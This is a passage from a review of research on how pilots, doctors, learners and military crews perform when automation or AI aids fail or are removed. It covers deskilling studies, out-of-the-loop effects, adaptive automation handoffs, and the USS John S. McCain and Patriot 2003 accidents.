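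A pilot's total flight hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Pilots who had spent more of their careers on older, less automated airliners moved the controls somewhat differently, but they did not keep the aircraft closer to its intended path or speed. The number of approaches flown by hand in the past month, which ranged from none to ten and averaged three, mattered more. Pilots who had flown more of them held a steadier airspeed on the approach. After adjusting for total hours, the correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance, but this one was among the strongest.

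The correlation may reflect pilots' choices rather than the effect of practice. Pilots can often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, and those who do it badly have good reason to leave the autopilot on. Some told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22", because they might stray outside their limits if they switched off the automation, but their skills would fade if they left it on.

Comparing short-haul and long-haul crews gets around part of this problem, because route length largely determines how often pilots land. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 short-haul first officers, who had made about 17 landings in the past 30 days, and 27 long-haul captains, who had made about three. The airline picked nearly all of them at random and put the test on their work schedules, so the sample wasn't made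 up of confident volunteers.

After the autopilot and flight director failed before the final approach, seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers flew outside the limits that pilots must meet to keep their licences. These numbers are small, but the captains were clearly less accurate, with a typical error more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically.

The captains were also 20 years older on average, so age could have explained the gap. Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann addressed this in *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 pilots that also included short-haul captains and long-haul first officers.

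| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots less accurate. This suggests that age and time since flight school were not the main cause, because either would have favored the long-haul first officers over the short-haul captains. The 126 pilots seem to include those from the earlier test, so the two results are not independent.

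Aircraft type is another confounder, because all the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and all the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, acknowledge this but point out that Airbus designed its aircraft to handle alike. They also found that short-haul pilots kept correcting their height in 78% of the measured stretches of the approach, compared with 57% for long-haul pilots, who more often left a small, steady error uncorrected. Leaving the error could be a sign of lost skill or a sensible way to fly a heavy aircraft. Testing the same pilots before and after they moved from one fleet to the other would help show which explanation is right.

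### Does hand control last or not?

These findings and *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) both seem to contradict the 747 experiment. Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots rated themselves higher than that.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers defined an error. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course on the approach only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's tests used the licensing limit of one dot on the display, about half as far. When flying on raw data, at most three of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots (19%) failed the looser standard, and 26% of the long-haul captains failed the stricter one. The two samples may well have been about equally skilled, even though one research team called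 the result "mostly intact" and the other called it erosion.

Casner and colleagues also found no link between recent practice and hand-control errors on the arrival or the approach, whereas the other studies found that practice mattered. But only two of the pilots in Casner's study ever practised on raw data, so there was almost nothing to compare.

The studies agree more on which part of hand-flying is weakest. Most of the hand-control errors in the 747 involved speed, and in the 737, holding a steady speed was the skill most clearly linked to recent practice. A large jet loses speed slowly and its engines respond slowly, so the pilot has to plan ahead. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they fly by predicting what the aircraft will do next. Speed control is therefore partly a cognitive skill, even though pilots do it by hand. If speed control is what fades, the 737 evidence supports the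 view that automation harms pilots' thinking more than their movements.

### An experiment with random assignment

Unlike these studies, Volz's thesis *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018) controlled how much automation people used, in a desk task. Volz first interviewed pilots about planning a flight. They said calculation and estimation were the skills most likely to fade. Several preferred to let software do the exact sums, but made a rough estimate themselves so they would notice if an answer looked wrong. In their experience, novices often accepted the software's answer even when they had typed in the wrong numbers.

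Volz then taught flight-planning calculations to students who had never done them, such as finding the heading in a crosswind or the fuel needed for a trip. The students came in five times over nine weeks. Volz assigned them at random to three groups:

- One group always used an E6-B, a hand-held calculator with rotating scales that pilots have long used for planning.
- The second group alternated between the E6-B and a tablet version that automated the work.
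- The third group used the E6-B on the first visit, the tablet on the next three, and the E6-B again on the last.

The students who had relied on the tablet for three visits lost the most skill and reported the highest workload when they went back to the manual tool. Those who alternated between the two lost less, and those who always worked by hand lost the least. Because Volz assigned the groups at random, differences in the students' ability or attitude to automation probably don't explain these results, although 13 of the 59 students dropped out before the study ended.

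The experiment shows that using an automated aid does not maintain manual skill. It is less clear whether automation itself causes skill loss, because no group went without both tools for eight weeks, and such a group might have lost just as much skill as the students who used the tablet. The students were also beginners who had used the manual tool only once before switching, while the 747 pilots had once mastered their manual skills. We can therefore infer little about experienced crews from how quickly the students lost the skill.

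*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight current airline pilots with 16 experienced pilots who had been away from flying, eight for 6 to 12 months and eight for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed to suffer more than planning, predicting or communicating. Knowledge of the automation itself, including the autopilot and the flight management system, was the most vulnerable. Volz's interviews also point to estimation as a weak spot. But the groups in the simulator study were small, and Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away was not the only cause of the differences.

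### From airliners to military crews

The navigation results probably carry over to military crews who lose a map display. A pilot without satellite positioning has to work out the aircraft's position from separate clues, keep checking the chart and decide what comes next, which the 747 pilots did badly. The slow altimeter is a reasonable stand-in for some kinds of spoofing, since the display looked normal and no fault warning sounded. It may have been easier to catch than spoofing, because a correct altimeter was within sight, and a spoofed crew may have nothing so convenient to check.

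The more encouraging findings about hand control are harder to apply to military operators. The 747 pilots learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back that early training. A gunner or drone operator who has used an automated aid since the first day of training may never have had the manual skill. The airline pilots also flew so much that in about eighteen months they would have logged as many hours as the pilots studied by Holt and colleagues had averaged in the F-16.

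An airliner also feels much the same when the pilot switches off the autopilot, so every ordinary takeoff and landing by hand is useful practice. Ordinary flying does not prepare an A-10 pilot for manual reversion in the same way, because the pilot normally flies by hand with hydraulic power and the controls feel different without it.

Radar operators and intelligence analysts who lose their aids need the kinds of skill that declined most among the 747 pilots. Volz's students, who did calculations at a desk, are a closer match for this work than any of the pilots, but beginners calculating fuel still differ greatly from an experienced analyst deciding which report to believe.

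Crew size matters too. In the 747 experiment, the second pilot kept quiet while the first flew off course or through an assigned altitude. A real colleague might have spoken up, so a crew of two or more could do better than these results suggest, unless they are all looking at the same false display. A lone fighter pilot has no one else in the cockpit to catch the mistake.

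## How people perform after an AI assistant is taken away

Many AI aids keep the user working on the task, unlike an autopilot, which flies the aircraft while the pilot watches. They mark suspicious objects in an image, recommend a decision or write a first draft, and the user accepts, corrects or rejects the result. Someone who does this all day may still get little practice at searching, deciding or writing unaided.

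### Losing a skill or never gaining it

Relying on an AI assistant can leave people less able to work without it. Experienced people can lose skills they once had, which researchers call deskilling, and beginners can fail to learn those skills because the assistant did the work from the start.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is easier to see than a beginner's failure to develop a skill, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. Deskilling is also easier to treat, at least in principle, by bringing back the practice that the aid displaced. A beginner has no earlier score for comparison. A trainee's unaided work may even improve every month while falling further behind that of someone who learned without the aid.

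A definition in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers both harms. In simplified form, it is:

λ = Y(after using AI) − Y(never had AI)

Y is how well people perform unaided at a given time, so a negative λ means that using the AI made their unaided performance worse. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, so researchers have to estimate the second one, ideally from a similar group who worked without AI over the same period. People's own earlier performance is a good substitute only if nothing else changed in the meantime.

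Employers' ordinary records are little help in measuring how people perform after losing an AI assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use cover huge numbers of people but do not show whether they are gaining skills, and that controlled experiments can measure skills only on a small scale.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen.

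Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

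The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before they had been using AI and 22.4% (145 of 648) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

The fall has other possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, though they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination.

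The clinics were also much busier in the second period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors may have looked less carefully. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out (the withdrawal time), which would have helped to test this.

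Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that the doctors achieved before they had any AI. Something that changed for every colonoscopy in the second period, such as the workload, would explain both falls. Deskilling could also explain them, but only if the AI made up for just part of the lost skill.

A few doctors account for much of the result. The detection rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Rates also fell the most at the clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

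Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of AI's effects on human work, also point out that two secondary measures did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop proportionally similar to that in the main measure, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per patient, but these are so rare that the data cannot rule out a fall of almost half.

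### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. In the research on skill decay, people lost skills they had stopped practising, but these doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less focused and less motivated when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which physicians reading mammograms got worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. If the problem is attention, attention might return faster than a lost skill. But telling people that the aid is off may not restore their attention, since the Polish doctors could see when they had no AI.

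van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable explanation. Doctors with a reliable aid may shift their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel lining. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published alongside it, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

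### Later colonoscopy studies

One such trial has since appeared. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones, which count adenomas.

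| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial makes a large loss less likely but doesn't rule it out. The AI had also made no measurable difference to what these doctors found while it was on, and people who get little from an aid may not come to depend on it.

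The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but did not keep the improvement. Their rate looks higher in the last phase than in the first, but the difference disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did most of the work in each phase. Their colonoscopies in the two phases were about 17 months apart on average, so one might have expected them to improve anyway. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether the aid held back their learning.

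Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings of the two studies may both be correct. They tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The harm may therefore fade once people get used to working without it.

Other colonoscopy studies are no more alarming. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors they followed for three years kept up their detection rate without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, a response to critics of that study, they caution that the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better work on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. They studied only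 six doctors, so individual talent could account for the difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Learners who had AI from the start

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning is stronger, because several research teams have run experiments with a control group that had no AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better in practice sessions than students without it, but worse on problems they later had to solve alone. A version of the chatbot designed to tutor students largely prevented this harm.

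A much larger study, also summarised there, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) estimated that students who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance exams. The students chose whether to use AI, so the researchers had to separate its effect statistically from other differences between them. But unlike almost all of the experiments, the study covers years rather than a single session.

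*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI. After it was taken away, they did significantly worse than people who had worked without it and were more likely to give up. Liu proposes that people come to expect immediate answers and lose the habit of struggling with a problem. Giving up would be a serious problem for a crew that had just lost an aid, even if its members still had the skills to do the work.

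Professionals learning something new may also be affected. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 programmers. Those who worked with AI understood the code less well and were worse at reading and debugging it, especially if they had used the AI passively. Programmers need these skills to catch an AI's mistakes, so the aid may also have made them worse at supervising it.

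Margondai and colleagues, however, cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills instead of eroding them. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem. Whether this difference matters depends on how much of the problem people give the chatbot.

### Asking for help and asking for the answer

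Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how people perform after AI help is removed. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, and then alone again. In the middle phase, 42 people had no AI. The other 82 could ask for the correct position of one object at a time, losing a fraction of a point per request. The deduction was nearly twice as large for 39 of them as for the other 43.

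All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. An estimate of λ for cheap help is therefore 1.32 − 1.95, or −0.63 objects per minute. People with cheap help ended up faster than they had started but probably slower than they would have been without it. The evidence for this difference is weak, since it passed only a lenient statistical test. The evidence is clearer for time per puzzle in the last phase, when people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds, compared with 92 for people who had had no AI, and were no more accurate.

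When the researchers used scores from the middle phase to predict how people would do alone in the last phase, the predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. A supervisor who sees only what people achieve with an aid will probably overestimate how well they would do without it.

The share of their time that people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, while the number of times they asked did not, once the researchers had allowed for initial ability and independent effort. People chose how long to try, so the more motivated ones may have both tried longer and learned more.

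An experiment that changes how people use an aid avoids this problem. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without help. One group never had AI. The other four had a chatbot that gave hints by default and the full answer only if people explicitly asked.

After every problem, people in two of these groups received a short feedback message that described how they had just used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice on the next problem. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. In two groups, one of which also received the feedback, people earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for.

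| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Access to the chatbot alone did not significantly lower test scores. Maier and colleagues think this is because people had to ask for full answers. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did, whereas 61% of people in one of Liu's experiments said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

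Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about 50%. Both results are borderline. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and the test-score result would not have been statistically significant under the usual two-sided test. The two groups with feedback scored about 65% on average, against about 60% for the two AI groups without it. The group with no AI also scored about 65%, so at best the feedback kept the chatbot from harming learning and did not make it better than having no AI.

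Deducting points made people consult the chatbot less often overall, but it did not significantly change how often they asked for full answers, and it did not improve their scores. Simply telling staff to use an AI aid less might fail for the same reason, because they could give up the useful hints along with the answers.

People who asked for more full answers also did worse on the test. Each 10-percentage-point increase in such requests was associated with 32% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Some of this must reflect existing skill, because people who are bad at fractions need more answers and would score lower anyway. The researchers adjusted for how confident people felt but had not tested their skill before the practice.

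These experiments suggest that an aid harms learning most when it supplies finished answers and the user accepts them without first trying the work. They are much weaker evidence about experts, because all of them measured what people learned over a short period, such as an hour of work on fractions, and not what happens to a skill that someone has used for 20 years.

### Image analysts, planners and targeting staff

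None of these studies tested military image analysts, planners or targeting staff, so the nearest civilian findings have to serve.

Colonoscopy is the closest match for experienced image analysts, because both jobs involve searching images for something small and easily missed while software marks possible finds. The Polish study is the better guide to an aid that comes and goes, such as one on an unreliable network link, since its doctors also switched between working with and without AI. The Norwegian trial is closer to a unit that loses its aid for good and has time to adjust. A commander could reasonably plan for some drop in detection when an aid fails suddenly, but neither study gives a figure that would apply to military image analysis, because the targets are so different. Doctors find an adenoma in about a quarter of patients, while an analyst may search hundreds of images for a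 vehicle that the enemy has camouflaged.

Targeting staff who check an AI's suggestions have a different job, because they judge whether something is true. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Rani and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims with AI help over several weeks. The help made them more accurate immediately, but their accuracy at the start of each session did not improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined from week to week. No group worked without AI over the same weeks, so people may just have grown tired of the task. Still, the study does not support the hope that staff will learn to judge targets well by watching an AI do it.

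The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment and the students who lost their flight-planning tablets in Volz's are a fair comparison for military planners, who also have to fit many dependent parts together. But both groups were learning something new, so they are a poor guide to how officers who planned by hand for years before AI arrived would perform.

The experiments on learners are more relevant than those on doctors to recruits who have an AI aid from their first day. Such a recruit could get excellent results with the aid but have very little ability without it, and nobody would know until the aid failed. The Polish trainees who learned with AI later did better, which is a reason not to assume that this will happen. Beginners can learn from an aid that points out what they missed, provided they have looked for themselves first.

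## Noticing that an aid has failed and taking over

A crew that has kept all its manual skills can still fail in the first few minutes after an aid stops working, because it has to find out what has gone wrong while the aircraft, ship or battle keeps moving.

### Four steps against the clock

The crew must detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, rebuild its understanding of the situation and then act. People can fail at any step. Most of the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's experiment who noticed a slow altimeter still followed it and left their assigned altitude. A navigator who correctly concludes that someone is spoofing the satellite receiver still has to work out where the ship is.

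Researchers call the crew's picture of events situation awareness. A widely used model by the engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who perceives a low fuel reading may fail to comprehend that a tank is leaking or to project that the aircraft will fall short of its base.

Each step in taking over from a failed aid takes time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ship's crew needs 20 seconds to notice a failure, 40 to diagnose it, 30 to work out where the ship is heading and 15 to turn. The total is 105 seconds. If the ship is 90 seconds from a reef, it runs aground even though the crew makes no mistakes. An alarm that cuts detection to 2 seconds brings the total down to 87, which is just enough. Slowing the ship before anyone has diagnosed the fault would also give the crew more time.

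### Out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when an aid that has been making decisions stops working. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a computer program that applies rules taken from human experts. The researchers varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail.

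People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a computer choose a route can see the same information as someone choosing it themselves, but doesn't have to compare the options or think about what the information means.

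This problem is separate from skill decay. People were slower to take over even in laboratory sessions, which are too short for skills to fade. Refresher training may restore a faded skill, but it does not help a crew know what has happened in the past ten minutes. To keep up with events, the crew needs some part in the task while the aid is working. This explanation is consistent with the results from Hancock's simulator, where pilots who kept the decision to fire responded faster to their instruments.

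### More help, harder falls

Other researchers have asked whether the difficulty grows with the amount of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that three of them co-wrote. They call its finding the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

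The meta-analysis divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and checked whether people's results followed the same order. A correlation of +1 means results always rose with more automation, −1 means they always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent direction.

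| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation failed. This pattern was strongest in experiments comparing systems that only supplied information with systems that also chose the action, where the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after returning to manual control was −0.90.

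That last figure has greatly influenced advice to designers, but it appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same Berlin laboratory. The wider result is also limited, because most of the people tested were students and the method used only the order of the results and whether the differences were statistically significant. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how many more seconds a crew would take or how many more errors it would make.

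The distinction between informing and choosing is useful for military AI. Software that marks possible vehicles in an image leaves an analyst to decide what they are and what to do about them, while software that ranks targets and recommends a strike leaves the analyst much less to work out. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers of AI decision aids often automate people's decisions without meaning to, and that users may become passive supervisors. If so, an aid that officially only advises could cause the same problems as one that acts.

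The trade-off is worth making only if the aid fails rarely enough. If an aid gives a crew 1 unit of benefit on each mission where it works and does 20 units of harm on each mission where it fails, the crew breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 21, or about 5%. The crew would therefore benefit from an aid that fails on 1% of peacetime missions, but would be worse off using it in wartime if an enemy can jam it on 30% of missions, unless the crew can make each failure much less harmful.

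### A disagreement over nuclear plants

Military crews are trained professionals, so it matters whether the lumberjack effect holds outside laboratory studies of students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The operators carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support.

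The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews handled failures. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on one may reveal little about the other.

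Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their main objection was that a valve in the plant failed while the computer aid kept working. More help from a working aid might well make it easier to deal with a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

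They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in how crews handled the failures. Operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight.

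The objection about the valve is right as far as testing the theory goes, but real crews do face this kind of failure. Automation often keeps working as designed while a sensor or machine it relies on fails. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a later paper by Skraaning and Jamieson, uses three aviation incidents to argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. A crew that loses an aid to jamming resembles the people in the meta-analysis, but far fewer experiments have studied the different situation of a crew whose aid keeps working on false data.

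Not all the nuclear studies agree with Jamieson and Skraaning, either. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that high automation gave good performance and a lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness. On balance, the lumberjack effect is a good reason to test military crews after a sudden failure, but it is a poor basis for predicting how badly they will do.

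### Who decides when control changes hands

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of passing tasks between a pilot and adaptive automation. This kind of automation takes over tasks when a pilot seems overloaded and gives them back when the pilot has capacity to spare.

Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions at a desktop simulator. They had four tasks to manage at once: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. A model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate was too high, the system selected the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. The automation was deliberately imperfect, designed to score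 80% to 85%.

With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest handing over or taking back a task, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the computer transferred the task without asking, and the aviator could not overrule it. The researchers also used two versions of the display, a "transparent" one with an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a handoff, and an "opaque" one without that panel.

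The simulator paused occasionally, and the aviators answered questions about the situation. The table gives their average scores on two kinds of question (from 0 to 1), their radio score (out of 100), and a measure of how well they handled the tasks together. Higher is better in every column.

| Display and handoff | Comprehension | Projection | Radio task | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.70 | 0.21 | 48 | 0.62 |
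| Opaque, voluntary | 0.85 | 0.36 | 62 | 0.64 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.57 | 0.72 | 41 | 0.76 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.82 | 0.54 | 77 | 0.83 |

Aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handoffs, whichever display they had. But one of the comprehension questions was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People who had flipped the switches themselves would naturally remember, so memory may explain part of the advantage. Aviators who controlled the handoffs did slightly worse on questions about what was in front of them at that moment, such as which lights were on.

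Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs with an opaque display as the normal setting. Their evidence reasonably supports the advice on handoffs but not the advice on displays. They write that the extra panel made multitasking and the monitoring of warning lights worse and that the opaque display improved projection, but the figures in their own results table show the opposite on all three. The aviators rated their workload about the same with either display. Until the laboratory explains the contradiction, this study gives designers no good reason to hide information from pilots.

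While the computer was managing the fuel, aviators spent 12% to 14% of their viewing time on that task if handoffs were voluntary, and 18% to 33% if they were forced. The report treats less looking as a sign of healthy trust, but it could also mean that a crew notices a failure later.

No aid failed in any of the sessions. The study tested planned changes of control, whereas a jammed or broken aid returns a task to the pilot without the pilot's permission. Its results are only indirectly relevant to failures, in that a pilot who already knows which tasks the computer is doing will have less to work out when it stops. An earlier experiment on a simulated juice-pasteurising plant offers some support. *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (Blitch, 2012) reports that taking the automation away hurt trainees only if it had switched itself on during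 their training.

### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. Ten sailors died in the collision. The crew had lost track of which station was controlling the steering. Investigations by the US Navy (2017) and the National Transportation Safety Board (2019) both found that the ship never physically lost steering.

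The helmsman had been handling both the steering and the throttles. The captain saw that this was too much for one person in a crowded strait and ordered a second sailor, at the next station, to take the throttles. The crew mistakenly transferred the steering as well. The helmsman's controls no longer moved the rudder, and the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship on course. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered the crew to slow down, but the throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the sailor at the second station slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept its speed for another 68 seconds, which pushed the ship further left. The ship collided about three minutes after the report of lost steering, just as the crew was regaining control from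 a compartment at the stern.

The crew noticed the problem at once but misdiagnosed it. They responded as if the steering had failed, when it was working at the next station. According to the Navy, nobody on the bridge then clearly understood what was turning the ship or how it was moving relative to the tanker.

The steering system was in backup manual mode, which removed the computer-assisted modes' safeguard against one station taking the steering without the other's agreement. The Safety Board listed the loss of this safeguard among the causes of the accident. In this respect, the manual mode was easier to get wrong than the computer-assisted modes, though a sailor might reasonably expect it to be simpler and safer.

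The Safety Board mainly blamed poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. Better training or a better design alone might have prevented the accident, but we can't tell from this case which would have mattered more.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that classifies radar tracks and can fire missiles automatically while its crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado on March 23, 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot.

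The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the Patriot's electronic challenge, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery was working without its usual communications, so it could not check the classification against the wider air picture. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board noted that Patriot crews learned to react fast and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

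Confusion over modes contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), soldiers saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered launchers to be made ready, but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

The Patriot software misidentified some friendly aircraft because they fit its rules for threats. There was no ordinary malfunction, and no enemy had spoofed the radar. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) pointed out that, with 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units, there were millions of opportunities for such a mistake. A fault could therefore be too rare for any one crew to have seen before and still kill people somewhere in the force.

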